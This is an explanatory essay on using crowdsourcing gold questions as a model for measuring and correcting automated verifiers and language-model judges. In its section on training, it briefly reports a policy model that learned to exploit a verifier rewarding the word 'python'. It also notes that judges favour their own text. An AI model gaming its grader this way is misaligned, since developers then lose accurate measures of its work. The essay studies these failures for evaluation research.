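# Gold questions in crowdsourcing as a precedent for anchoring automated verifiers

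## What gold questions are and why verifiers are compared to crowd workers

A gold question is a test item hidden in ordinary work, whose correct answer is already known to whoever sets the work. Crowdsourcing platforms, which pass small paid jobs to strangers over the internet, use gold questions to find out which workers they can trust. AI developers face a similar problem when they use programs and language models to grade more model output than any human staff could read. They check these automatic graders against small collections of expert-labelled answers. Crowdsourcing researchers have studied the problem with human workers for well over a decade, which raises the question of how much of what they learned applies to automatic graders.

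### Paid work in small pieces

Crowdsourcing means outsourcing work through an open call. On some sites designers compete for a prize, and on others freelancers bid for contracts. Gold questions are used mainly on marketplace sites, which *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) describes as trading in "micro-tasks" such as tagging a picture or translating a piece of text. A requester (the person or firm that posts and pays for the work) splits a large job into thousands of these tasks and puts them on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) puts the typical pay at a few cents a question. Much of the demand comes from machine learning researchers, who need human labels in bulk to train their systems.

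Suppose a shop pays workers to identify which of 10,000 photographs show a shoe. The shop does not know the answers and knows little about the workers, and a careless worker's submission looks much like a careful one's. The platform may not be able to tell them apart either, since in a marketplace the requester usually controls the design of the task. Jin and colleagues report that as platforms grew and attracted people of more varied ability and motivation, label quality fell and cheating became common. The shop could have an expert check every answer, but that would take about as much work as having the expert label the photographs.

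Requesters have three basic remedies, and they often combine them.

Workers take an entry test before they get access to the paid task. The test is a short quiz that a computer marks against stored answers, and anyone who scores above a threshold gets in. Daniel and colleagues cite an experiment by Heer and Bostock on how people read charts, in which such tests identified unprepared workers. But workers know when they are taking the quiz, so someone can answer it carefully and then click through the next 500 photographs without looking.

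With a majority vote, the requester buys several answers to each item and keeps the most common one. If five workers each have a 70% chance of being right about a photograph, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single worker. So voting needs a mostly reliable crowd and enough answers per item, which multiplies the cost. It also gives every answer the same weight. In *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021) point out that the vote can fail when only a few highly accurate workers know the correct answer, because the others outvote them.

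Hidden gold items fill the gap that the entry test leaves. The shop has someone it trusts label 100 of the photographs, then mixes them, unmarked, with the rest. The computer compares a worker's answers on these gold items with the stored labels, and the shop uses the score to estimate the worker's accuracy on the photographs nobody has checked. The estimate's reliability depends on how closely the gold items resemble the others, and it assumes that the worker cannot tell them apart. The shop also pays twice for each gold item, first to establish the answer and then to have the crowd label it again.

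### What a requester can do with the score

The most familiar use of gold questions is to remove workers who score too low. Platforms that filter workers typically discard everything a removed worker has submitted, including correct answers. Jin and colleagues note that other workers then have to redo those items, which takes more time and money.

A requester can instead keep all the answers and weight them by each worker's score on the gold items. Two workers who got 19 of 20 gold items right can then outweigh three who got 11 of 20, even though the three would win a plain majority vote. Weighting uses what a mediocre worker does know, provided the score fairly reflects that worker's accuracy.

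Gold questions can also train workers. A worker who mislabels a boot as "not a shoe" sees the right answer and learns that the requester counts boots as shoes. Some requesters set up a separate training task in which workers answer questions until they reach a required accuracy. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite evidence that this helps when the work involves complicated tools, but they add that the examples chosen for training can bias workers' later answers. Also, once a worker has seen the answer to a gold question, the requester can no longer use it to test that worker.

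### reCAPTCHA: one known word and one unknown word

The simplest working example of a hidden gold item comes from outside paid work. In the 2000s, people were solving more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day, typing out the distorted letters that websites show to keep automated programs out. At the same time, archives were scanning old books and newspapers whose print was often too faded for optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns images of text into digital text. *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) described a system that used the CAPTCHA typing to help transcribe these scans.

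Two OCR programs read each scanned page. A word went to human readers if the programs disagreed about it or if it was missing from an English dictionary. A website visitor then saw two distorted words in random order, one of these doubtful words and a "control" word whose answer the system already had. If the visitor typed the control word correctly, they passed, and the system recorded their other answer as a plausible reading of the doubtful word. Visitors weren't told which word was the control, so they had to make an honest attempt at both. The control words came from the same supply of print that both OCR programs had failed on, so they looked like the doubtful words.

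A single control word gave only weak evidence about a visitor, so the system also used voting. Each human reading counted as one vote and each OCR reading as half a vote. A reading needed 2.5 votes to win, so two people and one program were enough if they agreed. If the first three people agreed with each other and contradicted both programs, the system accepted their reading and made the word a new control word, so new gold questions came from the answers of people who had passed earlier ones.

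On 50 *New York Times* articles with 24,080 words in total, reCAPTCHA got 99.1% of the words right, against 83.5% for one of the OCR programs alone. The 99.1% reflects the combined effect of control words, repeated readings, voting and some later automatic corrections, so it does not isolate what the control words contributed. The researchers took their correct answers from two professional transcribers and checked by hand every word where reCAPTCHA differed from the professionals. They found 189 errors in the professional text, almost as many as the 216 that reCAPTCHA made. Without this check, mistakes in the answer key would have been counted as reCAPTCHA's errors. Because the researchers checked only the mismatches, they would have missed any error that the professionals and reCAPTCHA had in common.

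The control word was also an imperfect test of people. Overall, 96.1% of attempts succeeded, but the rate was 93.7% for four-letter words and 96.7% for seven-letter ones, probably because a longer word gives the reader more context. Some errors that make a worker look bad are therefore due to the difficulty of the item.

### Automated verifiers and their checks

A verifier here is an automated grader, a program or model whose verdicts developers use to score or train another model. The simplest verifiers are ordinary programs that compare an answer with a stored one or run tests on a piece of code. They are fast and consistent, but they can make the same mistake every time. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found faults in the tasks and the grading, including a grader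 that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive set-up, the model scored 95%.

Many outputs, such as essays, mathematical proofs and customer-service conversations, can be good in many ways and have no stored answer to compare with, so developers use a language model as the verifier. In the simple setup that OpenAI's developer documentation describes, the developer writes grading instructions, a template inserts the output and any reference answer, and the grading model returns a number. The software limits the number to the permitted range and enters a zero if the reply is not a number, so the grader's error counts against the output.

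Developers use the verdicts to compare models and to detect when a new version has become worse at something. They also use them to train models. OpenAI's interface for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) accepts a grader as part of the training job. These uses require far more verdicts than experts can supply. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) describe expert graders as the gold standard, but expensive and slow. Their best model grader using a single rubric did about as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, and took several orders of magnitude less time and money.

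Much like the shop with its photographs, the developer gets verdicts quickly and cheaply but cannot tell from a verdict alone whether it is right. Asking a second model may not resolve this, since it can make the same mistakes as the first. Language models used as judges can also prefer text that they generated themselves. Developers therefore have people they trust, usually experts, label a small number of outputs, and they compare the verifier's verdicts with those labels. The labelled outputs form a trusted set. Anchoring here means using a trusted set to measure a verifier, to correct its results or to limit how far anyone relies on it.

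Anthropic's guide recommends this practice. It advises developers to calibrate model graders closely against human experts until the two differ little, after which occasional human review is enough. One of its examples is Descript, whose AI agent edits video. Descript moved from manual grading to model graders that apply criteria written by its product team, and people recalibrate the graders periodically. The guide doesn't give agreement rates.

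*sudo L7* (2026), a study of whether coding agents can do the work of senior software engineers, compared three candidate model graders with engineers. On five tasks, a second engineer repeated the first one's labelling. Each model grader agreed with the first engineer on 85–86% of the individual grading criteria, and the second engineer agreed on 85%. The graders differed more when picking the better of two attempts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched the first engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 13 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 9. These figures are encouraging for the models, but they may be inflated, because where all the model graders agreed on a verdict, the engineers saw it before they confirmed or overturned it. A requester who wrote the answer key after seeing the workers' answers would likewise tend to overestimate the workers' accuracy.

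An automatic grader's averages can also be accurate when its individual grades are wrong, because overly generous and overly harsh grades cancel out. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tested an automatic grader of mathematical proofs on 840 solutions by 14 models that human experts had already graded. The average grade it gave each model correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. On the advanced problems, over a larger pool of 170 internal models, the correlation was 0.87. The paper still recommends keeping human checks wherever the grade of a particular solution has to be right.

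Good performance on one trusted set is also weak evidence of good performance on the next job. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compared model graders on two computer-science exams and found that their ranking on one exam did not carry over to the other. It recommends checking a grader on the exam it will actually grade. Similarly, the shop's workers who do well on gold photographs of furniture may still be poor judges of shoes.

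### How the two settings line up

| Crowd work | Automated grading | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Developer | The developer may also have built the verifier, or the models it grades |
| Worker | Verifier | A requester has many workers; a developer often has one verifier or a few |
| Ordinary item | Model output awaiting a verdict | Outputs can be long, with no single right answer |
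| Gold item | Output with a trusted label | Experts may disagree about the label |
| No clear counterpart | Policy model | Its outputs can change in response to the verdicts |

The difference in the second row changes what gold questions are for. A requester can replace a weak worker with another, but a developer who finds a verifier weak may have no better one, and running more copies of it mostly repeats its mistakes. Known answers are then less useful for deciding which grader to drop than for working out how wrong the remaining one is, and in which direction.

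The last row shows the larger difference. The verifier grades the outputs of a policy model, and developers may train the policy model on those grades. Labelling a photograph of a shoe doesn't change the photograph, but a policy model in training shifts towards whatever the verifier passes, including outputs it passes by mistake.

*QED-Nano* (2026) trained a small model to prove theorems and had to choose a verifier for the training run. The project first assembled a test of 438 human-graded solutions to 22 problems. For a second test, closer to what the verifier would meet in training, it drew 60 problems from the training material itself. These had no human labels, so the project took the grades of another model, Gemini 3 Pro, as the truth.

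A requester who relies on gold questions assumes that a worker's score on items with known answers carries over to the other items, that workers cannot tell which items are which, and, if there is a vote, that the voters do not all make the same mistake. Which of these assumptions still hold when the grader is a program or a language model and another model is trained on its verdicts?

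## Scoring a grader on known answers, then removing or reweighting it

Once a worker has answered some gold items, the requester has to decide what the score is good for. The crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower described one procedure in 2011. A new worker begins in a training phase, which ends when the worker has answered four gold items correctly. CrowdFlower then mixes gold items into the paid work and keeps a running score:

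accuracy = 1 − (gold items missed ÷ gold items shown)

A worker who has missed 3 of 15 gold items has an accuracy of 80%. The software makes no decision until it has shown the worker four gold items. After that, it warns workers whose accuracy falls to a set level and removes those who drop below 70% from the job.

The training phase filters out few workers, so the 70% cutoff has to separate accurate workers from guessers. A worker who is right 80% of the time needs five items on average to get four right, and someone who flips a coin on yes-or-no questions needs eight.

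### How often the 70% rule gets it wrong

With four gold items, a worker can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so they need at least three right answers to stay in the job. The 80% worker gets all four right with probability 0.8⁴, about 41%, and exactly three right with probability 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2, also about 41%. That leaves an 18% chance of removal. The coin-flipper gets at least three right in 5 of the 16 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, and therefore stays in the job 31% of the time.

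Judging workers once, after twenty gold items, cut both errors. But the *Guide To* test question settings from Appen, CrowdFlower's successor, says that a contributor who falls below the minimum accuracy "at any time" must be removed. Checking after every gold item gives a good worker many more chances to be removed for a bad run.

| When the software checks | 80% worker removed | Coin-flipper kept |
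|---|---|---|
| Once, after 4 gold items | 18% | 31% |
| Once, after 20 gold items | 9% | 6% |
| After every gold item from the 4th to the 20th | 45% | 1% |

Suppose 80 good workers and 20 coin-flippers join a job. Repeated checks would remove nearly all the coin-flippers, but also about 36 of the good workers, so most of the people removed would be good. A requester with plenty of applicants may accept that loss. Amazon Mechanical Turk has a similar threshold built in. Under its *Assignment Review Policies*, a requester can supply an answer key and have the software approve any assignment that scores high enough.

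### Why one accuracy figure misleads

*Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, a talk by Ipeirotis, describes a worker whom more gold items would not have caught. The job was to sort websites for advertisers into four classes, from G (suitable for a general audience) to X (pornographic), and this worker marked almost every site as G. Ipeirotis estimated the worker's error rates without relying on gold, by comparing the worker's answers with those of nine others. The talk presents these rates as a confusion matrix, a table showing how often a grader gives each possible answer for each true answer. The table below compares the matrix's G and X entries with those of an invented careful worker from the same talk.

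| True class | All-G worker answers G | All-G worker answers X | Careful worker answers G | Careful worker answers X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 99.947% | 0.053% | 80% | 20% |
| X | 99.153% | 0.847% | 20% | 80% |

If 85% of the sites are G and 15% are X, a worker who always answers G without looking at the sites gets 15% of them wrong, while the careful worker gets 20% wrong. A minimum accuracy of 70% would keep both workers, and a minimum of 82% would keep only the one who always answers G. But the two rows of that worker's confusion matrix are almost the same, so the requester learns almost nothing about a site from that worker's answer.

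A requester can partly fix this by choosing the gold questions to suit. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* advises equal numbers of yes and no answers among the test questions. On ten G sites and ten X sites, the all-G worker would score about 50% and the careful worker about 80%.

Language models used as verifiers show a milder form of the same behaviour. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most models passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked good because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

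It looks less impressive next to a program that passes everything. The accuracies below follow from the 7.5% share. The last column gives Youden's J, which is the verifier's sensitivity (the share of correct outputs it passes) plus its specificity (the share of wrong outputs it fails), minus 1. J is 0 for a grader whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth and 1 for a perfect grader.

| Verifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | J |
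|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 0 |
| A model at 96% and 25% | 96% | 25% | 90.7% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 0.37 |

Accuracy ranks the three in exactly the wrong order for anyone who needs to find bad feedback.

A more formal reason to prefer J applies when a developer wants to compare models. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that the measured difference between two models' pass rates is, on average, the true difference multiplied by J. If one model succeeds on 60% of tasks and another on 70%, the measured gap will average about 2 points with a verifier whose J is 0.21, and zero with a verifier that passes everything. In the paper's simulation of 100,000 cases, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges just as J does) picked the best of three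 candidates 75% of the time, against 67.5% for ordinary accuracy. The simulation drew the judges' error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so it included far more very inaccurate judges than a developer would seriously consider. J also weights sensitivity and specificity equally, so someone who worries more about false passes should look at the two figures separately.

Verifiers differ in whether they more often pass wrong answers or fail right ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that one language-model verifier passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of right ones on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. A rule-based checker on the same benchmark passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of right ones. One specialised reward model (a model trained to score answers) failed 39.2% of right answers and passed only 2% of wrong ones. A trusted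 set therefore needs a good number of both right and wrong answers, even if one kind is rare in the developer's real data.

### Turning scores into weights

Appen also weights the answers of workers who stay above its threshold. Appen's *How to Calculate a Confidence Score* gives an example in which eight people say whether a burrito contains beef, chicken or vegetables. For each answer, the software adds the accuracy scores of the people who chose it. Beef gets 4.47 out of a total of 7.25, so the software selects beef with a confidence of 0.62.

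Adding up accuracies still gives weak workers too much say. Take a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely beforehand, and suppose that each worker is right with a known probability p, whichever answer is true. Suppose also that, once the true answer is fixed, one worker's mistake says nothing about another's. By Bayes' rule, each yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1 − p), and each no vote divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, in which each worker's vote has the weight

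log(p/(1 − p)).

With log-odds weights, a worker who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 55% of the time gets 0.20. If one worker of the first kind says yes and three of the second kind say no, these weights favour yes by 2.94 to 0.60, and yes is right about 91% of the time. Summing the workers' accuracies instead would favour no by 1.65 to 0.95. A worker who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. One who is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, which reverses their vote and makes it as useful as that of a worker who is right 70% of the time.

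A confusion matrix allows a grader's passes and fails to have different weights. The verifier described earlier passes 96% of valid outputs and fails 25% of invalid ones. A pass raises the odds that an output is valid by a factor of only 0.96/0.75, or 1.28, while a fail lowers them by a factor of about six. An over-generous grader's rare fails therefore deserve more weight than its passes. Jain and colleagues applied this to their 14 models by marking feedback as invalid if at least four models failed it. With a simple majority, the estimated share of valid feedback was off by up to 4.8 percentage points for the six models that experts had labelled. The four-vote veto reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. It still caught only 31% of the invalid feedback, so it improved the estimated shares much more than the individual verdicts. The researchers also needed expert labels to choose the threshold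 of four.

Ipeirotis describes a more extreme case of a useful grader with a terrible score. The chief executive of AdSafe, an advertising company, rated websites too strictly, calling 80% of G sites PG and all PG sites R. If 85% of sites were G and 5% were in each other class, he would be wrong on 73% of them, and CrowdFlower's rule would have removed him. But his errors were consistent. Every site he rated PG was really G, and his G and X ratings were always right. Only his R ratings were ambiguous, since those sites could be PG or R. A requester who corrected his PG ratings to G, and guessed between PG and R for the sites he rated R, would be wrong on about 5% of all sites.

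Ipeirotis therefore objects to thresholds because they drive out decent, useful workers and give good workers no reason to do better than the minimum. He would keep the decent workers and pay each one according to how many people with the same confusion matrix it would take to reach the required quality.

The translation works only if the requester knows the whole confusion matrix, which has twelve error rates for four classes. Twenty gold items drawn at random from Ipeirotis's mix would contain only one X site on average.

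### The case for a small group of good workers

Li and Liu (2015) note in *Cheaper and Better* that extra workers could never make the weighted answer worse if requesters knew every worker's reliability exactly, but requesters have only estimates. With ten gold items, quite a few workers will get all ten right by luck, and the log-odds formula gives them infinite weight. Li and Liu found that a few such workers could make the result unstable even when the weights were capped. They preferred a linear weight, the worker's estimated accuracy minus the accuracy of pure guessing, which stays within bounds.

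They then asked which workers to use. For yes-or-no questions, their method gives each worker (2p − 1)² points, where p is the worker's chance of being right, then adds up the points and divides by the square root of the number of workers. Four workers who are right 90% of the time score 1.28 as a group. Adding six who are right 60% of the time lowers the score to 0.89, so the method leaves them out. Because p is estimated from gold items, the method also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each worker's points. After ten gold items, a worker with eight right contributes 0.29 points, while one with six right contributes −0.07.

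Li and Liu tested this on three real datasets, in which 31 people answered general-knowledge questions, 35 matched technical terms to Wikipedia pages and 39 identified birds. Each trial used ten gold items. The method always chose fewer than ten workers, and their combined answers were about as accurate as those of much larger groups, sometimes more accurate. However, the score is biased towards small groups because it comes from an upper limit on the error rate that treats every added worker as a full source of noise, even one whose vote has almost no weight. The experiments are better evidence than the formula, but they cover pools of fewer than 40 people with very few gold items, the conditions in which estimated weights are least reliable.

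A gentler way to avoid infinite weights is to give a worker who gets c of n gold items right a weight of log((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)). Ten out of ten then gives a weight of 2.4, and five out of ten gives zero. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, uses this formula to argue for the opposite policy with machine graders.

### Does calibration rescue the weak judges?

Li's paper, from May 2026, covers four benchmarks in which each judge picks the better of two responses. The panels range from 38 judges on JudgeBench to 174 on RewardBench 2. Li combines the judges' votes into a probability, then calibrates it by fitting a curve on half of the labelled items so that the panel's confidence matches how often it is right. Li tests the result on the other half using log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the panel gave to the correct answer, averaged over items. A panel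 that gives the correct answer a probability of 99% scores 0.01, and one that gives it 50% scores 0.69.

Before calibration, the best three judges together are right 80.3% of the time on JudgeBench, against 73.9% for the full weighted panel. After calibration, the full panel does better. Its loss is 0.016 on JudgeBench, against 0.019 for the best five judges, and 0.006 against 0.013 on RewardBench 2. Li concludes that developers should not discard weak judges for low accuracy alone, because their disagreements help identify uncertain items.

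The losses are hard to believe, however. Whenever a panel favours the wrong answer, it gives the correct one a probability below 50%, so its loss on that item is at least 0.69. Li reports an average calibrated loss of 0.023 for a plain majority vote on JudgeBench, which means that at most 3.3% of its calls could be wrong. Before calibration, the same vote was wrong on 29.6% of the items. Calibration normally makes a panel more or less confident in its answers, and it adds no information that could correct nine-tenths of the mistakes.

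The appendices confirm the jump in JudgeBench accuracy after calibration, from 70.4% to 100% for the majority vote and from about 74% to between 99.9% and 100% for the weighted panel. Li argues that calibration does not change the underlying preferences, since the items keep nearly the same order when ranked by score. But moving the cut-off can flip a quarter of the decisions without changing that order.

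One possible explanation is that the data always recorded the better response as "1", making "1" the right answer to every item. The calibration curve could then learn to output "1" whatever the judges chose, and it would be right on new items too. This fits another result: several flexible calibrators reached a loss of 0.001 on the test items, the lowest possible because the software caps probabilities at 0.999. Li attributes this to memorising the calibration items, but memorised answers shouldn't help on different items. When Li replaced the true labels with random ones, the loss rose to about 0.7, as expected under either explanation.

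Li describes shuffling the two responses before showing them to the added judges, but never says how the study coded the correct answers for calibration. The single-code explanation is an inference from the pattern of results, and the near-perfect losses remain unexplained. Until someone repeats the calculation with the codes shuffled, the comparison between full and selected panels is weak evidence for keeping every judge.

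This leaves a narrower case for keeping weak graders. The proof that extra judges cannot hurt applies when their reliabilities are known, a case Li and Liu had already granted. Li's uncalibrated results favour selection, probably in part because log-odds weights treat the judges as independent when many of them make the same mistakes. The veto used by Jain and colleagues is a better argument for keeping a weak grader, because the researchers knew in which direction the graders erred and could use that knowledge.

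### What changes when the grader is a machine

Dropping a verifier doesn't take away anyone's income, whereas CrowdFlower's rule does when it removes a good worker by bad luck. A developer can therefore set a strict threshold and reject candidate verifiers freely, as long as there is something better to replace them with.

Gold questions also add less to the cost per item for a verifier than for a crowd worker. Each worker has to be scored separately, so twenty gold items for a person who labels 500 photographs add 4% to the work. One version of a verifier may answer millions of items, so even a thousand expert labels add very little to the cost of each verdict. The developer therefore has no reason to judge it on only four items, and can estimate sensitivity and specificity separately.

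A developer with a single verifier has no other graders to reweight it against, but can correct its totals. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with sensitivity and specificity measured on a small human-labelled set:

true pass rate = (reported pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a verifier fails 10% of correct answers, passes 30% of wrong ones, and passes 60% of all answers, the corrected estimate is that 50% of the answers are correct. The correction divides by J, the pass rate on correct answers minus the pass rate on wrong ones. A verifier that passes everything has J = 0, so its pass rate can't be corrected.

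The formula assumes the verifier's error rates stay the same from one model to the next. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model it was grading became stronger. Suppose its sensitivity stayed at 90%. If the stronger model were right 60% of the time, the verifier would mark 87% of its answers correct, and a correction based on the old specificity would raise that estimate to 95%, even further from the true 60%.

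The score also applies only to the prompt and model version that were tested. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) gave a judge prompts with different mixtures of accepted and rejected examples. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of the answers on one video-question dataset and 83% on another, which was 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human consensus. When the examples were tilted equally far towards rejection, its acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the consensus. So a few lines in a prompt can make a reasonable verifier accept far too many answers, and a developer who edits them needs to measure the verifier again. A new release of the model also needs a new measurement. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that even releases of one model family differed in how often they reversed their verdict when two answers swapped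 places.

A bad verifier can do even more harm in training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) found, in theory and in programming experiments with random verifier errors, that the policy model improves when J is above zero, though more slowly as J gets smaller, and gets worse when J is below zero. When J is zero, as with the all-pass verifier, the model learns nothing useful. This standard is more forgiving than any crowd platform's 70% threshold, and a mediocre verifier often meets it.

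Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones, because the policy model can learn to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which the verifier wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model ended up solving 0.6% of arithmetic problems, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compared a verifier that accepted wrong numbers both above and below the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier passed fewer wrong answers at the start, so it would have scored better on a trusted set, but training with it gave worse results.

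## Choosing and making the known-answer items

A grader's score depends on the gold items as well as on the grader. The worker who marked almost every website G would do well on a random sample of sites and badly on an even mix of G and X sites. Before using gold questions to measure anyone, somebody has to decide which items to use and then find or make them.

Each item needs one answer that the requester can defend. If a photograph shows a slipper sock with a rubber sole, a worker could reasonably answer "not a shoe", and marking that answer wrong would punish a careful worker. The set needs a spread of right answers so that nobody can pass by giving the same answer every time. The items also have to resemble the ordinary work. They have to cover common mistakes, because otherwise a worker could make those mistakes and still pass.

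It is hard to make gold items indisputable, representative and quick to produce all at once. Picking easy photographs is the surest way to get indisputable answers, but it makes workers look more accurate than they are. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) advises requesters to use gold that represents the dataset and also covers edge cases and ambiguous tasks, but those are the items on which a single answer is hardest to defend. Gold for rare items also takes a lot of expert labelling. If only 3% of the shop's photographs show a shoe, an expert who wants 50 shoes has to label about 1,700 photographs picked at random.

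### How even should the answers be?

When one answer dominates the ordinary work, gold items can't both resemble that work and have an even spread of answers. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, tested which matters more. Their workers labelled product search results "Matching", "Not Matching", "Off Topic" or "Spam". An iPhone case, for instance, does not match a search for "iphone". They randomly assigned 255 workers to five versions of the job, which differed only in the gold. Workers had to get through 20 gold results before the paid work began, and they met more gold during it. When a worker got one wrong, the software explained the right answer, and it blocked workers who got too many wrong.

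The correct answer was "Not Matching" for 82.67% of the test items. The mix of answers in the gold sets ranged from nearly the reverse of this to nearly the same.

| Gold items "Not Matching" | Gold items "Matching" | Average worker's accuracy on the test items |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 72.7% | 69.0% |
| 23.3% | 58% | 70.8% |
| 47.3% | 45.3% | 74.9% |
| 56% | 34.7% | 76.3% |
| 84% | 12.7% | 79.0% |

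Individual workers did better the closer the mix of answers in the gold was to the mix in the test items. But the requester in this job took a majority vote of five workers, and the vote was more accurate with the most even mix (87.67%) than with the mix closest to the test items (85%). Le and colleagues recommend an even mix because of this result and a similar small peak in how often workers' "Not Matching" labels were right.

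The difference between the two votes could easily be luck. The reported shares fit a test set of 600 items exactly, so one vote got 526 items right and the other 510. If the two runs had used separate samples of 600 items, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. Both runs used the same items, which allows a sharper test, but that test requires the number of items on which exactly one vote was right, which the paper doesn't report. That number could be anywhere from 16 to 164, and the gap would meet the usual 5% standard only if it were below about 60. Even this test would understate the role of chance, because the votes came from only 25 workers who passed the training in one run and 17 in the other, and a few unusual workers can affect the votes on hundreds of items.

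Still, the gold could plausibly have moved the vote's accuracy and individual workers' accuracy in opposite directions. Voting added almost 13 points to the average worker's accuracy with the even gold and only 6 points with the lopsided gold. Workers who have learned that most answers are "Not Matching" will lean towards it when in doubt, so they make mistakes on the same items and a vote can't cancel them. Lopsided gold is also poor at catching lazy workers. Someone who always answers "Not Matching" would score 84% on the last set in the table and 47% on the middle one. The experiment cannot separate these two effects, because the same gold items trained and screened the workers.

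### Making new gold from solved items

If natural examples of a mistake are rare, a requester can make them. In 2011, Oleson and colleagues at CrowdFlower described a method they called programmatic gold, in which a program alters items with known answers so that the correct answer changes.

Suppose workers check whether a web page belongs to the restaurant in a directory listing. The requester looks through early answers for common mistakes and finds that many workers accept a page because the restaurant's name matches, without checking the address. The requester then takes a solved item, say a Boston restaurant with its correct page, and has a program change the city in the listing to Denver. The page stays the same, so the right answer changes from yes to no. The program also attaches an explanation, shown to workers who get the item wrong, that the page is for a restaurant in Boston but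 the listing is in Denver. One such rule can turn hundreds of solved listings into gold questions.

Other rules cover mistakes such as a page for a different business at the same address. The software draws evenly from the error types, so each worker sees all of them, including some that are rare in ordinary work. Finally, the requester withdraws items that workers contest. For example, the Boston restaurant may turn out to have a branch in Denver, so the altered listing is correct by accident and careful workers fail the item.

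According to Hettiachchi and colleagues, the CrowdFlower study indicated that programmatic gold lets a requester use more gold per question and get high-quality data without raising costs. The method suits work where a simple edit reliably changes the answer. With a larger supply, workers also see each gold item less often and are less likely to recognise it.

If a program only breaks correct items, the answer to every item it produces would be "no", so the set also needs unaltered items whose answer is "yes". Because the software draws evenly from the error types, a worker's score shows which mistakes the worker makes but no longer estimates their accuracy on ordinary listings.

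### Letting workers see the gold

Explaining a missed gold item to a worker reveals that the item was gold. Hettiachchi and colleagues measured how much such feedback helps on a harder task, in which workers drew boxes around every face in 140 photographs with 1 to 14 faces each. They scored each box by the area it shared with the correct box, divided by the total area the two covered, and gave zero for a missed face. The average score was 73.7 out of 100 without gold and 75.5 with the basic version of visible gold. In that version, about one item in five was gold, workers saw their boxes next to the correct ones afterwards, and the researchers warned them that poor work would bar them from future tasks.

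The study's headline gain of about 7% comes from a stronger version, which reached 79.3. It showed workers a running score, paid bonuses at set levels, immediately gave another gold item to anyone who failed one, and blocked workers who failed three in a row with a low average. Feedback and the warning together therefore account for about a third of the gain. The rest could come from the running score, the bonuses or the blocking, but the study did not separate their effects in the stronger version. Even the basic version did better than the other methods the researchers tried. Paying more for photographs with more faces gave 69.1, and paying a bonus afterwards for each correct box gave 59.5.

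Visible gold also helps whoever writes the answer key find mistakes, because workers who see the official answer can object to it. With hidden gold, workers who lose marks because the key is wrong never find out. Hettiachchi and colleagues recommend a button for flagging faulty items.

### The answer mix when the grader is a model

A language model used as a verifier normally has fixed weights. If the developer sends each item in a separate call, the model can't learn from the gold that most answers are "pass" and become biased toward that answer. Le and colleagues noted in 2010 that classifiers generally don't learn from test data as they process it, whereas workers do. The main danger in their experiment therefore doesn't apply to such a verifier, and the developer can choose the mix of gold answers purely for measurement.

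Lopsided examples in a judge's instructions pushed its acceptance rate far above the human consensus, and a lopsided batch of items graded in one call could have a similar effect. The order of items in a prompt can also affect how a model judges them. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) showed models a correct and a faulty version of the same hardware design together and asked which one met the specification. Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice on 20 of 114 pairs when the two versions swapped places. A developer should therefore present gold items to a verifier the way it will receive real ones, which usually means one at a time.

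Feedback on known-answer items doesn't train a frozen model, but the developer learns from it. A developer who reads the missed items and rewrites the prompt to fix them has used those items for training, and needs fresh ones to find out whether the new prompt is better.

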